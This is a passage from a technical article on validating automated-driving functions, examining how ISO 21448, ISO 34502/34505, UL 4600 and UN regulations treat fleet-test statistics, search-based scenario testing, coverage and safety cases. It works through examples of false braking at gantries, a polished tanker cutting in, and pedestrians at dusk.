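Clause 11 does leave room for search results to influence where test cars drive. Betschinske and colleagues cite a passage that allows manufacturers to select test routes by criticality. After the gantry finding, for instance, a manufacturer could send test cars west in the evening on highways with many overhead signs. Those kilometres would not represent average driving, so someone would have to correct for that before using them to calculate a rate.

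### Three million kilometres without a false braking

Annex C, which is guidance, works through the fleet test for false braking. Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct the calculation in these steps:

1. The manufacturer divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. If vehicles cover 600 billion kilometres and have 600,000 such collisions, human drivers cause one per million kilometres. ISO suggests the upper estimate of distance and the lower estimate of collisions, which makes the humans look as good as the data allow.
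2. This gives the tolerated rate $A$, here one false braking per million kilometres. A safety factor can tighten it, and a second factor corrects for collisions that followed justified braking.
3. False brakings are assumed to follow a Poisson distribution. They occur independently, and their expected number is proportional to the distance. A car at exactly the tolerated rate then drives a distance $\tau$ without any event with probability $e^{-A\tau}$.
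4. The manufacturer chooses a significance level $\alpha$, the highest acceptable probability that such a car passes by luck, and solves $e^{-A\tau}=\alpha$ for the distance:

$$\tau=-\frac{\ln \alpha}{A}.$$

At 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the required distance is about 3.0 million kilometres. Fifty cars driving 500 km a day would need four months. (ISO uses the symbol $\alpha$ for the confidence, not the significance. Anyone who put 0.95 into the formula above would get 51,000 km.)

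The comparison with human drivers is strict in one respect, because most false brakings do not end in a collision. On the other hand, ISO does not prescribe a confidence level, and Betschinske and colleagues report that its own example uses 67%. The choice matters a great deal. The table shows the distance for a tolerated rate of one per million kilometres, and the probability that cars of different quality complete it without an event:

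| Confidence | Distance without an event | Car at the tolerated rate passes | Car at half that rate passes | Car at a tenth of it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 1.1 million km | 33% | 57% | 90% |
| 95% | 3.0 million km | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 99% | 4.6 million km | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The 95% means that a car with the tolerated rate or a worse one passes at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a car which passes is acceptable. Calculating that probability requires an assumption about how likely each rate was before the test. The formula goes back to a Bayesian derivation by Littlewood and Wright, which assumes that all rates are equally plausible beforehand and gives the same distance.

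A single false braking before the end fails the test. Depending on the severity of the behaviour, the manufacturer must modify the system and restart the count from zero. The manufacturer may not keep driving until the average looks good, because each extension gives an unsafe car another chance to pass by luck. It could decide beforehand to tolerate one event, but the distance required for 95% confidence would then rise to about 4.7 million kilometres.

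Here a search can greatly improve the car's chance of passing, even though it adds no test kilometres. If the car brakes falsely once in 2 million kilometres, it has a 22% chance of completing the 3.0 million kilometres without a false braking event. If four out of five of these events happen at gantries in low sun, and the engineers find and repair that failure first, the rate falls to one in 10 million and the chance of passing rises to 74%. A search that found only failures too rare to matter would leave it at 22%.

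### Why a search run is not a distance

The runs of a search should not be converted into driving distance, because a search does not sample encounters as they occur on the road. Suppose that after the repair a new search of 10,000 runs finds nothing. If cars meet a low sun behind a gantry once every 1,000 km, the conversion would count those runs as 10 million kilometres of driving, more than three times the required distance, and the manufacturer could finish the validation in an afternoon.

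The calculation assumes that the runs are ordinary encounters. Step 3 takes the expected number of events to be proportional to distance, which holds for a fleet that drives a representative mix of roads. A search algorithm's runs are neither independent nor representative. If the search had found 300 failures, the same conversion would give 30 false brakings per million kilometres, and the engineers would rightly object that the algorithm was designed to find failures. They cannot reject the conversion in that case and still use it when the count is zero.

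A search that finds no failures could replace random encounters if it were at least as likely as ordinary traffic to hit every failing region that might exist, a condition that Frankl and colleagues consider very strong. Even then, the 10 million kilometres would cover only gantries. The tolerated rate applies to false braking from any cause, including steam from a manhole or a parked car on the outside of a bend, which the search did not vary. A fleet encounters such causes in ordinary driving, even if no one anticipated them.

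Betschinske and colleagues see the same difficulty in scenario-based testing generally. It has no direct quantitative link to mileage, and to substitute it for driving, a manufacturer would have to show that its scenarios cover at least as much as the fleet would. They found no coverage threshold in the literature for deciding when the scenarios cover enough.

### Clauses 12 and 13: release and monitoring

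Under clause 12, the manufacturer reviews what it has produced so far and argues that the function is acceptably safe, as the basis for a recommendation on release. ISO's 2021 draft includes nearly twenty pages of examples in Goal Structuring Notation, which draws a safety case as a tree of claims, reasoning and evidence. In such a tree, the gantry search would support the claim about signs in low sun, and the fleet test would support the claim about false brakings per million kilometres. Removing the search would not weaken the claim about the rate, because only the fleet test supports it.

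The search also supports the claim that the manufacturer looked for unknown scenarios systematically, which an assessor can check from the logs. This is a reason to trust the developers' diligence, but a diligent search with a poor simulator can still miss most of the scenarios that matter.

Clause 13, which covers the operation phase, was not in the 2019 forerunner. It requires the manufacturer to monitor cars in use and, among other things, to check whether the estimate of residual risk at release was accurate. Field reports can also reveal flaws in the search. If a customer's car brakes for a gantry at 110 km/h with the sun at 8 degrees, the failure lies within the ranges that the algorithm searched, so either the algorithm missed it or the simulator rendered the sun incorrectly. All earlier searches with the same setup that found no failures then deserve less credit. If the car instead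 brakes for a sign covered in wet snow, and snow was never a parameter, a longer search would not have found the failure. The engineers need a new logical scenario, and the process returns to clause 7.

### The missing measure of coverage

A manufacturer can follow all these steps and still not know whether it has tested enough scenarios, because ISO 21448 contains no measure of coverage and no method for generating scenarios. Birkemeyer and colleagues asked whether published methods could provide these. They collected 892 articles, of which 159 were relevant, and judged the methods by two requirements they derived from the standard. The scenarios must represent the whole operational design domain and foreseeable misuse, and they must help shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios.

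No group of methods met both. Methods that use optimisation, the review's term for search, are good at triggering hazardous behaviour. But they close in on the worst scenario they can reach, may get stuck at a local optimum, and leave most of the scenario space unexplored. They also concentrate on moving road users. The gantry failure depends on a bend, a sign and the sun, so the typical published search would have missed it. None of the other automated methods covered everything a real road may contain either, such as gravel, yellow lane markings, motorbikes, snow or a traffic light with a defective bulb.

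These gaps reflect what researchers had published by the end of 2022 more than what algorithms can do. A team concerned about the sun can add it to the parameters, and the review accepts that covering a limited domain is possible. The review also relied on judgement to decide which scenarios were hazardous. The tendency to exploit is harder to dismiss, because a search is meant to concentrate runs where failures seem likely.

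The review's remedy is to combine methods, and a companion experiment gives this some support. In *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) tested an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and planted faults in 50 copies of it. Their method systematically covers pairs of scenario elements, such as a vehicle type and a range of speeds, then draws exact values at random from the ranges. With 80 scenarios, it found significantly more faults than 80 scenarios with fixed values chosen by experts. Adding a simple feedback step, which redrew the values if nothing came into the sensor's view within ten seconds, improved the results further. The experiment covered only one driving function with random software faults, and its feedback step was far simpler than a real search algorithm,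 so it supports the general idea of combining coverage with targeted sampling more than any particular way of doing so.

### Sparse requirements on numbers

The other main criticism concerns quantities. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) try to give the standard consistent terminology and a breakdown of risk that would allow rigorous quantitative validation. In her slides, Putze says the binding part of the standard has rather few requirements compared with others, and she finds only clauses 6, 7 and 9 relevant to quantitative validation.

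Some of the problems are in the vocabulary. ISO defines an event as happening at a point in time, but the standard describes a hazardous event as a scenario, which lasts for a while. A fleet test that counts events per million kilometres therefore needs a rule for what one event is. For example, if the car brakes twice within three seconds for the same gantry, the rule must settle whether that is one event or two.

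Putze also objects to a formula in Annex C that links the tolerated rate of harm $A_H$ to a tolerated rate of hazardous behaviour $R_{HB}$:

$$A_H=R_{HB}\cdot P(E\mid HB)\cdot P(C\mid E)\cdot P(S\mid C).$$

The factors are the probabilities that the behaviour occurs in circumstances where it can do harm, that nobody can then control it, and that the outcome is severe. If one false braking in 20 causes a harmful collision, the manufacturer may tolerate 20 times as many false brakings as harmful collisions. Putze criticises how the formula uses conditional probabilities, the claim that these are known from field data, and the assumption that each harm is caused by a single hazardous behaviour.

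The gantry case shows why the conditional probabilities matter. $P(C\mid E)$ is the probability that the following driver cannot avoid the collision, and the formula assumes it is the same whatever made the car brake. But the low sun that interferes with the camera also dazzles the driver behind, who has just come out of the same bend. An average from field data would therefore understate the danger of the failure that the search found. Putze's own formula, in which every factor also depends on the triggering condition, would avoid this error, but it requires numbers that few manufacturers have.

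### Is a framework enough?

Defenders of ISO 21448 usually argue that ISO never meant to prescribe methods. ISO describes the document as "a general argument framework and guidance on measures", and it covers systems from emergency braking to full automation. A coverage figure that suits a braking assistant on highways would make little sense for a robotaxi in a city. ISO also notes that validation targets depend on the market and on how the vehicle is used, so a universal number would almost always be wrong.

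This is a convincing defence of the missing coverage threshold, since researchers have not agreed on one that ISO could have adopted. ISO returned to scenario coverage in the later 3450x series. The defence is less convincing for confidence levels. Two manufacturers with the same acceptance criterion but different confidence levels could drive 1.1 million and 4.6 million kilometres, and both could claim to have followed the standard.

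ISO 21448 gives manufacturers even more freedom with search results. Two manufacturers may each submit a search that found nothing, one using a method that had earlier detected 95% of independently planted weaknesses and the other using a method whose detection rate nobody had measured. Both can file the logs as validation results for unknown scenarios. An assessor could reject the second for lack of justification, but would have to know what to ask. ISO could require a measured detection rate with every such search and still let developers choose the algorithm.

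## What do the scenario-testing standards add?

ISO 21448 leaves manufacturers to decide which scenarios to test and how many are enough. Two later standards in the 3450x series supply part of the missing procedure. ISO 34502 describes how to derive a set of tests from a driving system and its roads, and manufacturers must apply it together with ISO 21448. ISO 34505 covers how to rate and rank the tests and evaluate them afterwards.

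### From risk factors to parameter ranges

Under ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), engineers start from the relevant scenario space, meaning the scenarios the car can encounter in its operational design domain. They then look for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. The annexes group critical scenarios by traffic, perception and vehicle control. For example, if another vehicle cuts in ahead of a self-driving car on the highway, a short gap would be a traffic factor, a bend that hides the other vehicle from the sensors would be a perception factor, and a slippery road would be a vehicle-control factor.

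ISO calls a scenario critical if it has at least one risk factor. This is a weaker condition than in the search literature, where a critical scenario usually means a crash or a near miss. ISO 34502 calls a scenario hazardous if harm occurs unless something other than the driving system prevents it. By that definition, a cut-in that no driver could survive is hazardous even if the software made no mistake.

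Engineers next need ranges for parameters such as the gap and the speeds. ISO's listed sources include traffic monitoring, accident records, insurance data and expert knowledge, and an annex relates the amount of traffic data to the accuracy of the ranges. The amount matters because recorded traffic understates the extremes. If engineers take the tightest gap in 10,000 recorded cut-ins as their lower limit, about one future cut-in in 10,000 will be tighter than anything they test.

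The procedure deliberately considers only general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, and not the failure of a particular machine-learning algorithm to classify an object correctly. ISO assigns that problem to an analysis of the system itself under ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. One advantage is that different manufacturers, or a regulator who knows little about the software, can use the same catalogue of scenarios. The disadvantage is that the catalogue may include low sun but will not include the signs that one manufacturer's classifier mistakes for lorries. A search with the real software in the loop can find those signs.

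ISO 34502 also makes use of adversarial findings, although its scope excludes cybersecurity. For example, if stickers on a traffic sign fool the camera, security engineers identify the relevant attacks under ISO/SAE 21434, and safety engineers then evaluate whether the system is robust against them.

### A careful driver as the benchmark

Before choosing exact values, the manufacturer sets safety test objectives. ISO describes two typical forms. One is a limit on how often an event occurs, such as no critical hazardous behaviour in a given number of hours of operation. The other is a reference model of performance, such as a requirement that the system prevent every accident that a competent and careful human driver could have prevented. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, contains a driver model of this kind for cut-ins.

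A simple version shows how the benchmark works. The other vehicle moves into the lane at a distance $g$ ahead and keeps driving slower than the car by $v$. A driver who reacts after time $t$ and then brakes with deceleration $a$ avoids a collision if

$$g \ge v\,t+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

If the reference driver reacts after 1.2 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², they need a gap of 16 metres to avoid hitting a vehicle that is 30 km/h slower. A crash therefore counts against the car if the gap was 18 metres, but not if it was 12. This removes the false rejections that Li and colleagues complain of.

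As with ISO 21448's acceptance criteria, a search can refute the reference-model objective by finding one preventable crash, but it cannot show that a frequency limit is met.

### Random tests for scenarios nobody has listed

ISO 34502 has a two-page annex, Annex K, on using constrained random testing to identify unknown critical scenarios. A program draws concrete scenarios at random, under constraints that exclude combinations that are impossible or of no interest. *Test Scenario Generation for Driving Simulators Using Constrained Randomization Technique* (2017) proposed this method because there were too many possible combinations of inputs to test within the available time and budget.

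Under ISO 34502, the draws come from the relevant scenario space, so they must stay within the operational design domain and the manoeuvres the system can perform. The safety test objectives guide the choice of values within those limits. For the cut-in, further constraints might require that the other vehicle fits into the gap and that the reference driver could have avoided the crash.

ISO 34502 accepts search as a way to find scenarios, but its note about the safety argument against unknown hazardous scenarios concerns randomly selected tests. According to the note, such tests "can support" that argument, and the annex itself is guidance, not a requirement. Another note under the same requirement allows engineers to generate concrete scenarios adaptively, using the results of earlier tests, which is in effect search-based testing. ISO also expects parameter variation to help find new risk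 factors and worst cases, and suggests varying known hazardous scenarios to explore unknown ones.

The difference makes sense if the random draws match the distribution of scenarios in traffic. However, ISO allows the scenario space specification to include statistical distributions but does not require it, and draws spread evenly over the parameter ranges would reveal no more about traffic than a search does.

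### Every point of the grid

A manufacturer might instead test every combination of the values its engineers choose. Suppose they choose 56 gaps from 5 to 60 metres, 10 speed differences up to 50 km/h, 5 lateral speeds for the vehicle cutting in and 6 speeds for the car itself, which makes 16,800 concrete scenarios. Also suppose the car needs only 0.5 seconds to react, so it avoids every crash that the reference driver could have avoided.

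*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) gives a precise definition of coverage for such a case. If each continuous parameter $p_i$ runs from $\underline{p}_i$ to $\overline{p}_i$, and each discrete parameter $j$ has a set $Q_j$ of possible values, the scenario space has the volume

$$V=\prod_{i=1}^{N}(\overline{p}_i-\underline{p}_i)\cdot\prod_{j=1}^{M}|Q_j|.$$

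Coverage is the share of this volume in which engineers have verified that the system is safe. A set of 16,800 points has no volume, so the engineers must also assume that the car behaves the same way between neighbouring points. If they can justify this assumption, their coverage is 100%.

In all 16,800 runs, the simulator drew the other vehicle as a grey saloon. On a real highway, the other vehicle is occasionally a tanker lorry with a polished steel tank, which reflects the road and the sky. The car's software waits until camera and radar agree that there is a vehicle ahead, which takes 1.7 seconds for such a tanker. A human driver sees the wheels and the lights and reacts as usual.

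| Other vehicle slower by | Gap the reference driver needs | Gap the car needs for a saloon | Gap the car needs for the tanker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 9 m | 5 m | 12 m |
| 30 km/h | 16 m | 10 m | 20 m |
| 40 km/h | 24 m | 16 m | 29 m |
| 50 km/h | 33 m | 23 m | 40 m |

At a speed difference of 30 km/h, the car hits the tanker at any gap between 16 and 20 metres, although a careful driver would have stopped in time. The grid includes those gaps and speeds but not the tank, so neither a finer grid nor a search algorithm that varies the same four parameters would find these collisions.

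If the engineers add the other vehicle's surface as a parameter with two values, ordinary and polished, the volume doubles and their coverage falls from 100% to 50%. Adding four kinds of weather, of which they had tested one, lowers it to 12.5%, although the tests they have run are the same. The ratio also ignores frequency, since polished tankers take up half of the new volume even if they account for only one cut-in in 500. A coverage figure therefore means little without the list of parameters behind it, and engineers can't tell from the list which parameters are missing.

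Li and colleagues describe the general problem in terms of sets. In practice, the generated scenarios cover only part of the possible ones, and engineers should select the critical scenarios from the generated ones. Even careful selection cannot include a scenario that the generator omitted.

One practical workflow does include a step where engineers could add the tanker. In *Workflows for safety engineers*, by ASAM, an association that develops standards for driving simulation, engineers first add details such as weather effects, roadside objects and other road users to a logical scenario. They then run a sensitivity analysis to find which parameters matter. The analysis cannot show that a vehicle's surface matters unless somebody has included it.

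Random testing has an advantage here because extra parameters add little work. Including twenty types of vehicle would increase the grid to 336,000 runs, whereas a random generator can draw the vehicle type along with the other parameters and still stop at 10,000.

Suppose one cut-in in 500 involves a polished tanker and, independently, one in 50 is tight, meaning the gap is at most 20% above what the reference driver needs. The car fails whenever both are true, which happens in one cut-in in 25,000. Ten thousand unconstrained draws from traffic would have a 33% chance of finding at least one such failure. If the engineers constrain the generator to tight cut-ins, they can expect about 20 failures from the same number of draws.

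They can even put an upper limit on the failure rate afterwards, as long as the scenarios drawn within the constraint keep the relative frequencies they have in traffic. If they repair the software and it passes 10,000 new tight cut-ins, the failure rate among tight cut-ins is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Tight cut-ins then cause fewer than 6 failures per million cut-ins of all kinds. These limits cover only the causes of failure that the generator can draw. In a simulator that cannot render reflections, the software would have passed the tanker scenario even before the repair.

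### Would a rare find gain or lose weight?

ISO 34505 (*Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, 2025) applies to systems that perform the whole driving task for at least part of a journey. Engineers may take scenarios from crash databases, recorded traffic, development experience, or synthetic variation of key parameters. A scenario found by search can therefore go into the test set if it is realisable, which would exclude, for example, a pedestrian leaping three metres sideways.

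ISO then defines three ratings:

- Prospective criticality reflects the number and weight of the risk factors. One possible measure combines the expected time to collision with the expected relative speed at impact.
- Complexity reflects how many factors multiply the possible combinations, such as dense traffic, rain and frequent lane changes.
- Exposure reflects how probable the scenario is, and engineers can measure it by how often the scenario occurs in real driving.

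Exposure is hard to rate for a single scenario found by search. ISO notes that a concrete scenario with exact values of continuous parameters has probability zero. For example, a cut-in at exactly 17.3 metres with a speed difference of exactly 29.1 km/h will never occur again. Engineers have to decide which neighbouring scenarios to group with it before they can rate exposure, which is the same problem as finding the failure region.

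The polished tanker would score low on these ratings because it is rare, is not complex, and has no more risk factors than any other lorry at that distance. ISO allows engineers to consider what they know about the system when they estimate criticality but does not require it, because the safety assessment comes after the test. A manufacturer could therefore learn that its car crashes in a scenario without raising that scenario's rating.

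ISO 34505 contains requirements on test priority, and a separate annex offers a method for sorting tests by several criteria at once. The tanker scenario's rank depends on how those criteria are weighted. A ranking by exposure puts ordinary tight cut-ins far ahead, because they are about 500 times as frequent. But suppose the software has already passed 10,000 random tight cut-ins by ordinary vehicles. Ordinary vehicles can then account for at most about 6 failures per million cut-ins, while the tanker accounts for 40 until someone repairs the software. A ranking by expected harm puts the tanker scenario first, because the software fails whenever that scenario occurs.

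A find can therefore count for more in deciding what to fix and test next while having little influence on the estimate of how often the car fails. ISO provides some basis for separating these uses, since it states that a test case's effectiveness depends on the goal and lists evidence for an argument and the discovery of failures as different goals. Frankl and colleagues separated debug testing from operational testing in much the same way. ISO 34502 also limits the harm from a low ranking, because it requires manufacturers to test every scenario they have identified as relevant to the objectives.

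A rare scenario found by search may also be unrealistic, which is another reason to be cautious about it. Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi (2025) point out that nobody knows how closely synthetic critical scenarios match real crashes and near-crashes. They define realism as this similarity and propose two metrics to measure it. The metrics are a sensible check on a whole collection of tests, but using them to filter single scenarios would be risky. A search for unknown hazards should find scenarios nobody has met before, and these may not resemble any recorded crash.

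### Counting what the tests covered

Under ISO 34505, engineers assess coverage from the test cases they executed, after comparing each one with its specification. They make this comparison because the car under test influences the scenario. If the plan calls for a 17-metre gap but the car slows down early, the other vehicle may cut in at 24 metres. That run does not test the 17-metre gap, so counting planned tests would overstate the coverage.

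ISO also sets requirements for checking whether the simulation was valid and how often the executed test scenario would occur in reality. It only makes recommendations on coverage, a measure that ISO 21448 lacks, so manufacturers can choose how strict to be. ISO 34502 also leaves the required level open, asking for "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space", where what is sufficient depends on the safety argument.

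ISO's definition of "macroscopic evaluation" could mislead an assessor because it describes an evaluation based on multiple executed test scenarios. Ten thousand search runs would meet that definition but provide almost no information about macroscopic risk as Betschinske and colleagues use the term.

Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Driving* calls for test generators that both provoke undesired behaviour and demonstrate coverage of the operational design domain within a limited budget. A manufacturer that does both should report the two sets of runs separately, because they justify different claims.

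### What regulators ask for

Manufacturers can choose whether to follow ISO standards, but they need approval to sell cars in many markets. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries voted separately on identical rules under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for this. The secretary of the responsible working party expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, while WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) puts the date about a month after adoption.

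According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposed global regulation requires an audited safety management system, validation by simulation, track tests and real-world tests, a safety case, and monitoring after launch. It does not define sufficiency by a single number. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley reads the January draft as emphasising the safety case instead of a single performance metric. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

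WAM reports that the adopted rules require automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. A preventable crash in simulation is therefore evidence against the manufacturer's claim, provided that the simulator is good enough. The manufacturer must show that its virtual tools meet credibility criteria, which matters even more when a search finds no failures than when it finds some. A simulator that predicts braking distances accurately may still be useless for scenarios involving polished steel. The accompanying guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as a draft, covers frameworks for simulation credibility but introduces no new obligations.

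Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, as adopted in 2022, suggested one death in 10 million hours of operation as an indicative acceptance criterion. By the zero-event calculation in ISO 21448, showing this directly with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death, or 68 years for 50 cars driving day and night. Manufacturers will therefore have to argue by other means, most obviously simulation. ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification on designing and validating automated driving systems, gives them guidance on the overall safety argument but has no legal force of its own.

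The UN's reliance on monitoring makes sense for failures like the one with the tanker. If each car meets 20 cut-ins a day, a test fleet of 50 cars would encounter the failure about once every 25 days, and 10,000 cars on the road would encounter it eight times a day. Monitoring would reveal it quickly, but only after customers had been exposed to it.

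## How does UL 4600 treat search results in a safety case?

UL 4600 prescribes topics for the safety case and leaves the choice of tests to the developer. Clause 1.2.3, quoted in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), describes the standard's contents as criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable. An assessor therefore judges the developer's reasoning, and a search that found no failures counts as evidence only to the extent that the developer can justify it.

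### Prompts instead of tests

Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement and lists prompt elements, which are points for the developer to consider. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* gives their four grades: mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended. Developers must address every mandatory prompt. They may depart from a required prompt that does not fit their product, and have more freedom with a highly recommended one, but must record the reason in both cases. Recommended prompts are optional. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, told the magazine that the standard is valuable because it forces developers to assemble their argument in a structured way, but that nobody can simply design a vehicle to it.

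*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that one of UL 4600's highly recommended prompts is to add up the vehicle's total risk. Suppose a search finds 100 weaknesses, each of which would cause a serious injury once in 10 million hours. Each one looks negligible, but together they would cause a serious injury every 100,000 hours. A developer that dismisses them one at a time has to explain in writing why it did not add them up.

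*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* also notes that UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk, after mitigation, as defined by the safety case. Developers decide what "safe" means and argue that their vehicle meets that definition, so they could choose a claim that their search results happen to support, such as "the car passes every scenario in our catalogue". But the standard also requires the argument to be compelling and valid for the environment where the vehicle will drive, so an assessor could object that passing a catalogue has no established connection to injuries on the road.

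According to the scope statement that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) publishes for UL 4600, the standard's requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient, and design teams are expected to add to its lists of prompts. The scope includes foreseeable abuse and physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor, whereas ISO 21448 excludes deliberate abuse. If a search algorithm finds that a strip of tape across the camera lens makes the car overlook pedestrians, a developer using UL 4600 has to address that finding in the safety case, even if only a vandal would put the tape there.

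UL (2019) approved the December 2019 voting draft for public release, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a principal contributor to the standard, put it online. The draft is mostly identical to the first edition. UL revised the requirements for safety cases in the second edition of March 2022, so the draft's clause numbers may not match the edition on sale.

### A claim about pedestrians at dusk

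Suppose a developer plans a robotaxi service on city streets at up to 50 km/h. At that speed the car covers 7 metres in the half-second before its brakes act and another 16 metres while braking at 6 m/s², so it needs 23 metres to stop. The developer adds a margin and calls a detection late if the software first recognises a pedestrian in plain view from less than 30 metres away. Part of the safety case might look like this:

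- Main claim: at dusk, the car detects pedestrians late in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters.
  - Claim A: no combination of light, clothing brightness, walking speed and oncoming headlights within the searched ranges causes a late detection. The evidence is a search of 20,000 simulated runs, in which the shortest detection distance was 34 metres.
  - Claim B: the simulator reproduces dusk closely enough for claim A to hold on real streets. The evidence is a comparison of simulated and recorded encounters.
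  - Claim C: late detections from all causes together stay below the limit. The evidence is a record of the test fleet's evening drives.
  - Claim D: the developer will notice soon after launch if any of these claims is false. The evidence is a monitoring plan with thresholds.

Only claim C directly supports the figure of 1 in 10,000. Claim A gives a reason to expect the fleet's record to hold in conditions the fleet rarely met. For example, if the fleet drove on dry September evenings, the search can cover people in dark coats against the headlights of oncoming cars in November.

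An assessor would raise several objections before accepting the search:

| Objection | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| The search may be bad at finding late detections | The share of weaknesses the search found after another team had planted them in copies of the software |
| Simulated pedestrians may be easier to see than real ones | Real encounters rebuilt in the simulator, with the difference in detection distance |
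| Engineers changed the software after the search | A record that links the 20,000 runs to the version on the road |
| Something the search never varied may delay detection | Fleet data from real evenings, and a list of the factors that the team considered and left out |
| The search does not show how often detections are late | Error rates from representative drives |
| Customers' cars may meet conditions that no test contained | Field indicators with thresholds, and someone with the authority to act on them |

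According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), a developer that claims acceptable perception performance under clause 8.4.1 of the UL 4600 draft must at least report how often the software misses objects and how often it detects objects that do not exist. A search for missed pedestrians supplies neither rate. It can even encourage developers to make the software report pedestrians on very weak evidence, because that is the easiest way to ensure that the search finds no misses. The car would then brake for pedestrians who are not there.

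Collecting the rates for the main claim takes little driving. If each of 50 test cars meets 100 pedestrians every evening, the fleet reaches 30,000 encounters in six evenings. If none of these involves a late detection, they would support the limit of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The developer has to count each pedestrian as one encounter, even if that pedestrian appears in 30 images over three seconds. The developer would also have to spread the six evenings over the year, because evenings in the same week share the same weather.

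A more serious claim would be that the car completely fails to detect a pedestrian in at most 1 of 10 million encounters. Showing that in the same way would take 30 million encounters, or about 16 years of evenings, so the developer needs the search much more and an assessor has more reason to examine it closely.

### Qualifying the simulator

An error in the simulator, the search algorithm or the program that scores the runs could invalidate the safety case. UL 4600 therefore covers tool qualification, meaning the evidence that a tool is good enough for how the developer uses it.

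Engineers tend to find simulator errors that produce false failures. When the simulated car misses a pedestrian, they look into the run and may discover that the simulator drew the person without legs. Nobody looks into a run in which the car stopped normally, so an error that makes pedestrians too easy to see can persist through all 20,000 runs. Before relying on a search that found no failures, a developer must therefore look for simulator errors that favour the car.

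One way is to rebuild 200 real dusk encounters in the simulator, with the same light and clothes, and compare the distances at which the software detects the pedestrian. Suppose the simulated distance is up to 6 metres too long. The shortest distance in the search was 34 metres, so the real one could be 28, and claim A fails even though the search found no failure. The developer could improve the simulator and repeat the search, or limit the car to 30 km/h at dusk. At that speed the car needs only 10 metres to stop, so an error of 6 metres would matter much less. UL 4600 allows either option because it doesn't prescribe the claim or the technology.

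The other tools need checks too. If the simulator crashes in 300 runs and the scoring program records every run without a late detection as a pass, the log will show 20,000 passes. Those crashes may all have occurred in the most complicated scenes. Engineers can test the whole chain by replacing the detector with an old version known to miss dark coats. If the search still reports no late detections, something in the chain is broken.

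A simulator also reflects the data that engineers used to build it. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, imagine 10 billion simulated miles, based on 100 million miles of recorded driving and checked against 10 million miles of road tests. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in the recordings and a 90% chance of not appearing in the road tests. If the recordings don't include the event, simulating a hundred times as many miles does not add it unless somebody thinks of it.

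### Pitfalls in arguing from tests

UL 4600 also lists pitfalls, which are arguments that developers find convincing but that often turn out to be wrong. Several apply to searches.

Developers may wrongly take credit for tests they ran before the last relevant change. If the team retrains the detector a week before launch, the 20,000 runs tested a different version from the one being launched. Even a small change can matter, because retraining can alter how the detector responds to scenes unrelated to the reason for retraining. The developer has to repeat the search on the final version or show why the change cannot affect the detection of pedestrians at dusk.

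Developers may also repeat the same search and fix what it finds until it finds nothing more, but the weaknesses that remain are mostly ones the search is bad at finding. Software testers call this the pesticide paradox.

A related mistake is to train the detector on data used as evidence in the safety case. Koopman and Wagner note that developers should not train machine-learning systems on safety validation data, but might do so inadvertently. Search makes this mistake easy to make, because engineers want to retrain on the images from failing runs. Setting aside a random sample of failures before retraining is not enough, since most would be near-copies of the ones used for training. It is better to set aside a whole group, such as every failure involving oncoming headlights, and test whether the retrained detector handles those too.

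A team that wants a clean record may be too quick to dismiss failures. If the search found 12 late detections and the engineers classed all of them as unrealistic, the safety case should include the 12 runs and the reasons for dismissing them, so that someone else can disagree.

### Who checks the argument?

UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor, explains that the assessor need not come from outside the company. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and each claim is traceable to its evidence. Experts from the development team examine the technical substance in a separate self-assessment. The final report states how far the developer conformed to the standard. The developer does not have to show the safety case to the public or any third party.

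A weak search could pass under this division of work. An auditor who follows claim A to its evidence finds a log of 20,000 runs, correctly dated and linked to the right software. The people who answer the technical question of whether the search could have found anything may be colleagues of those who designed it.

The developer can make this gap visible by adding a separate claim, such as "the search finds at least 90% of planted weaknesses that delay detection". An auditor who knows nothing about search algorithms can still see if this claim has no evidence. For a stronger check, an assessor could plant the weaknesses and keep them secret until the search is over.

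The guide describes the standard as it stood in 2021. Internal assessors are not necessarily weak, because they can see software and failure logs that a developer might refuse to show outsiders. But their employer wants to launch the service, so a search that finds no failures deserves more credit if an outsider measured how likely it was to find existing failures.

### Surprises and the heavy tail

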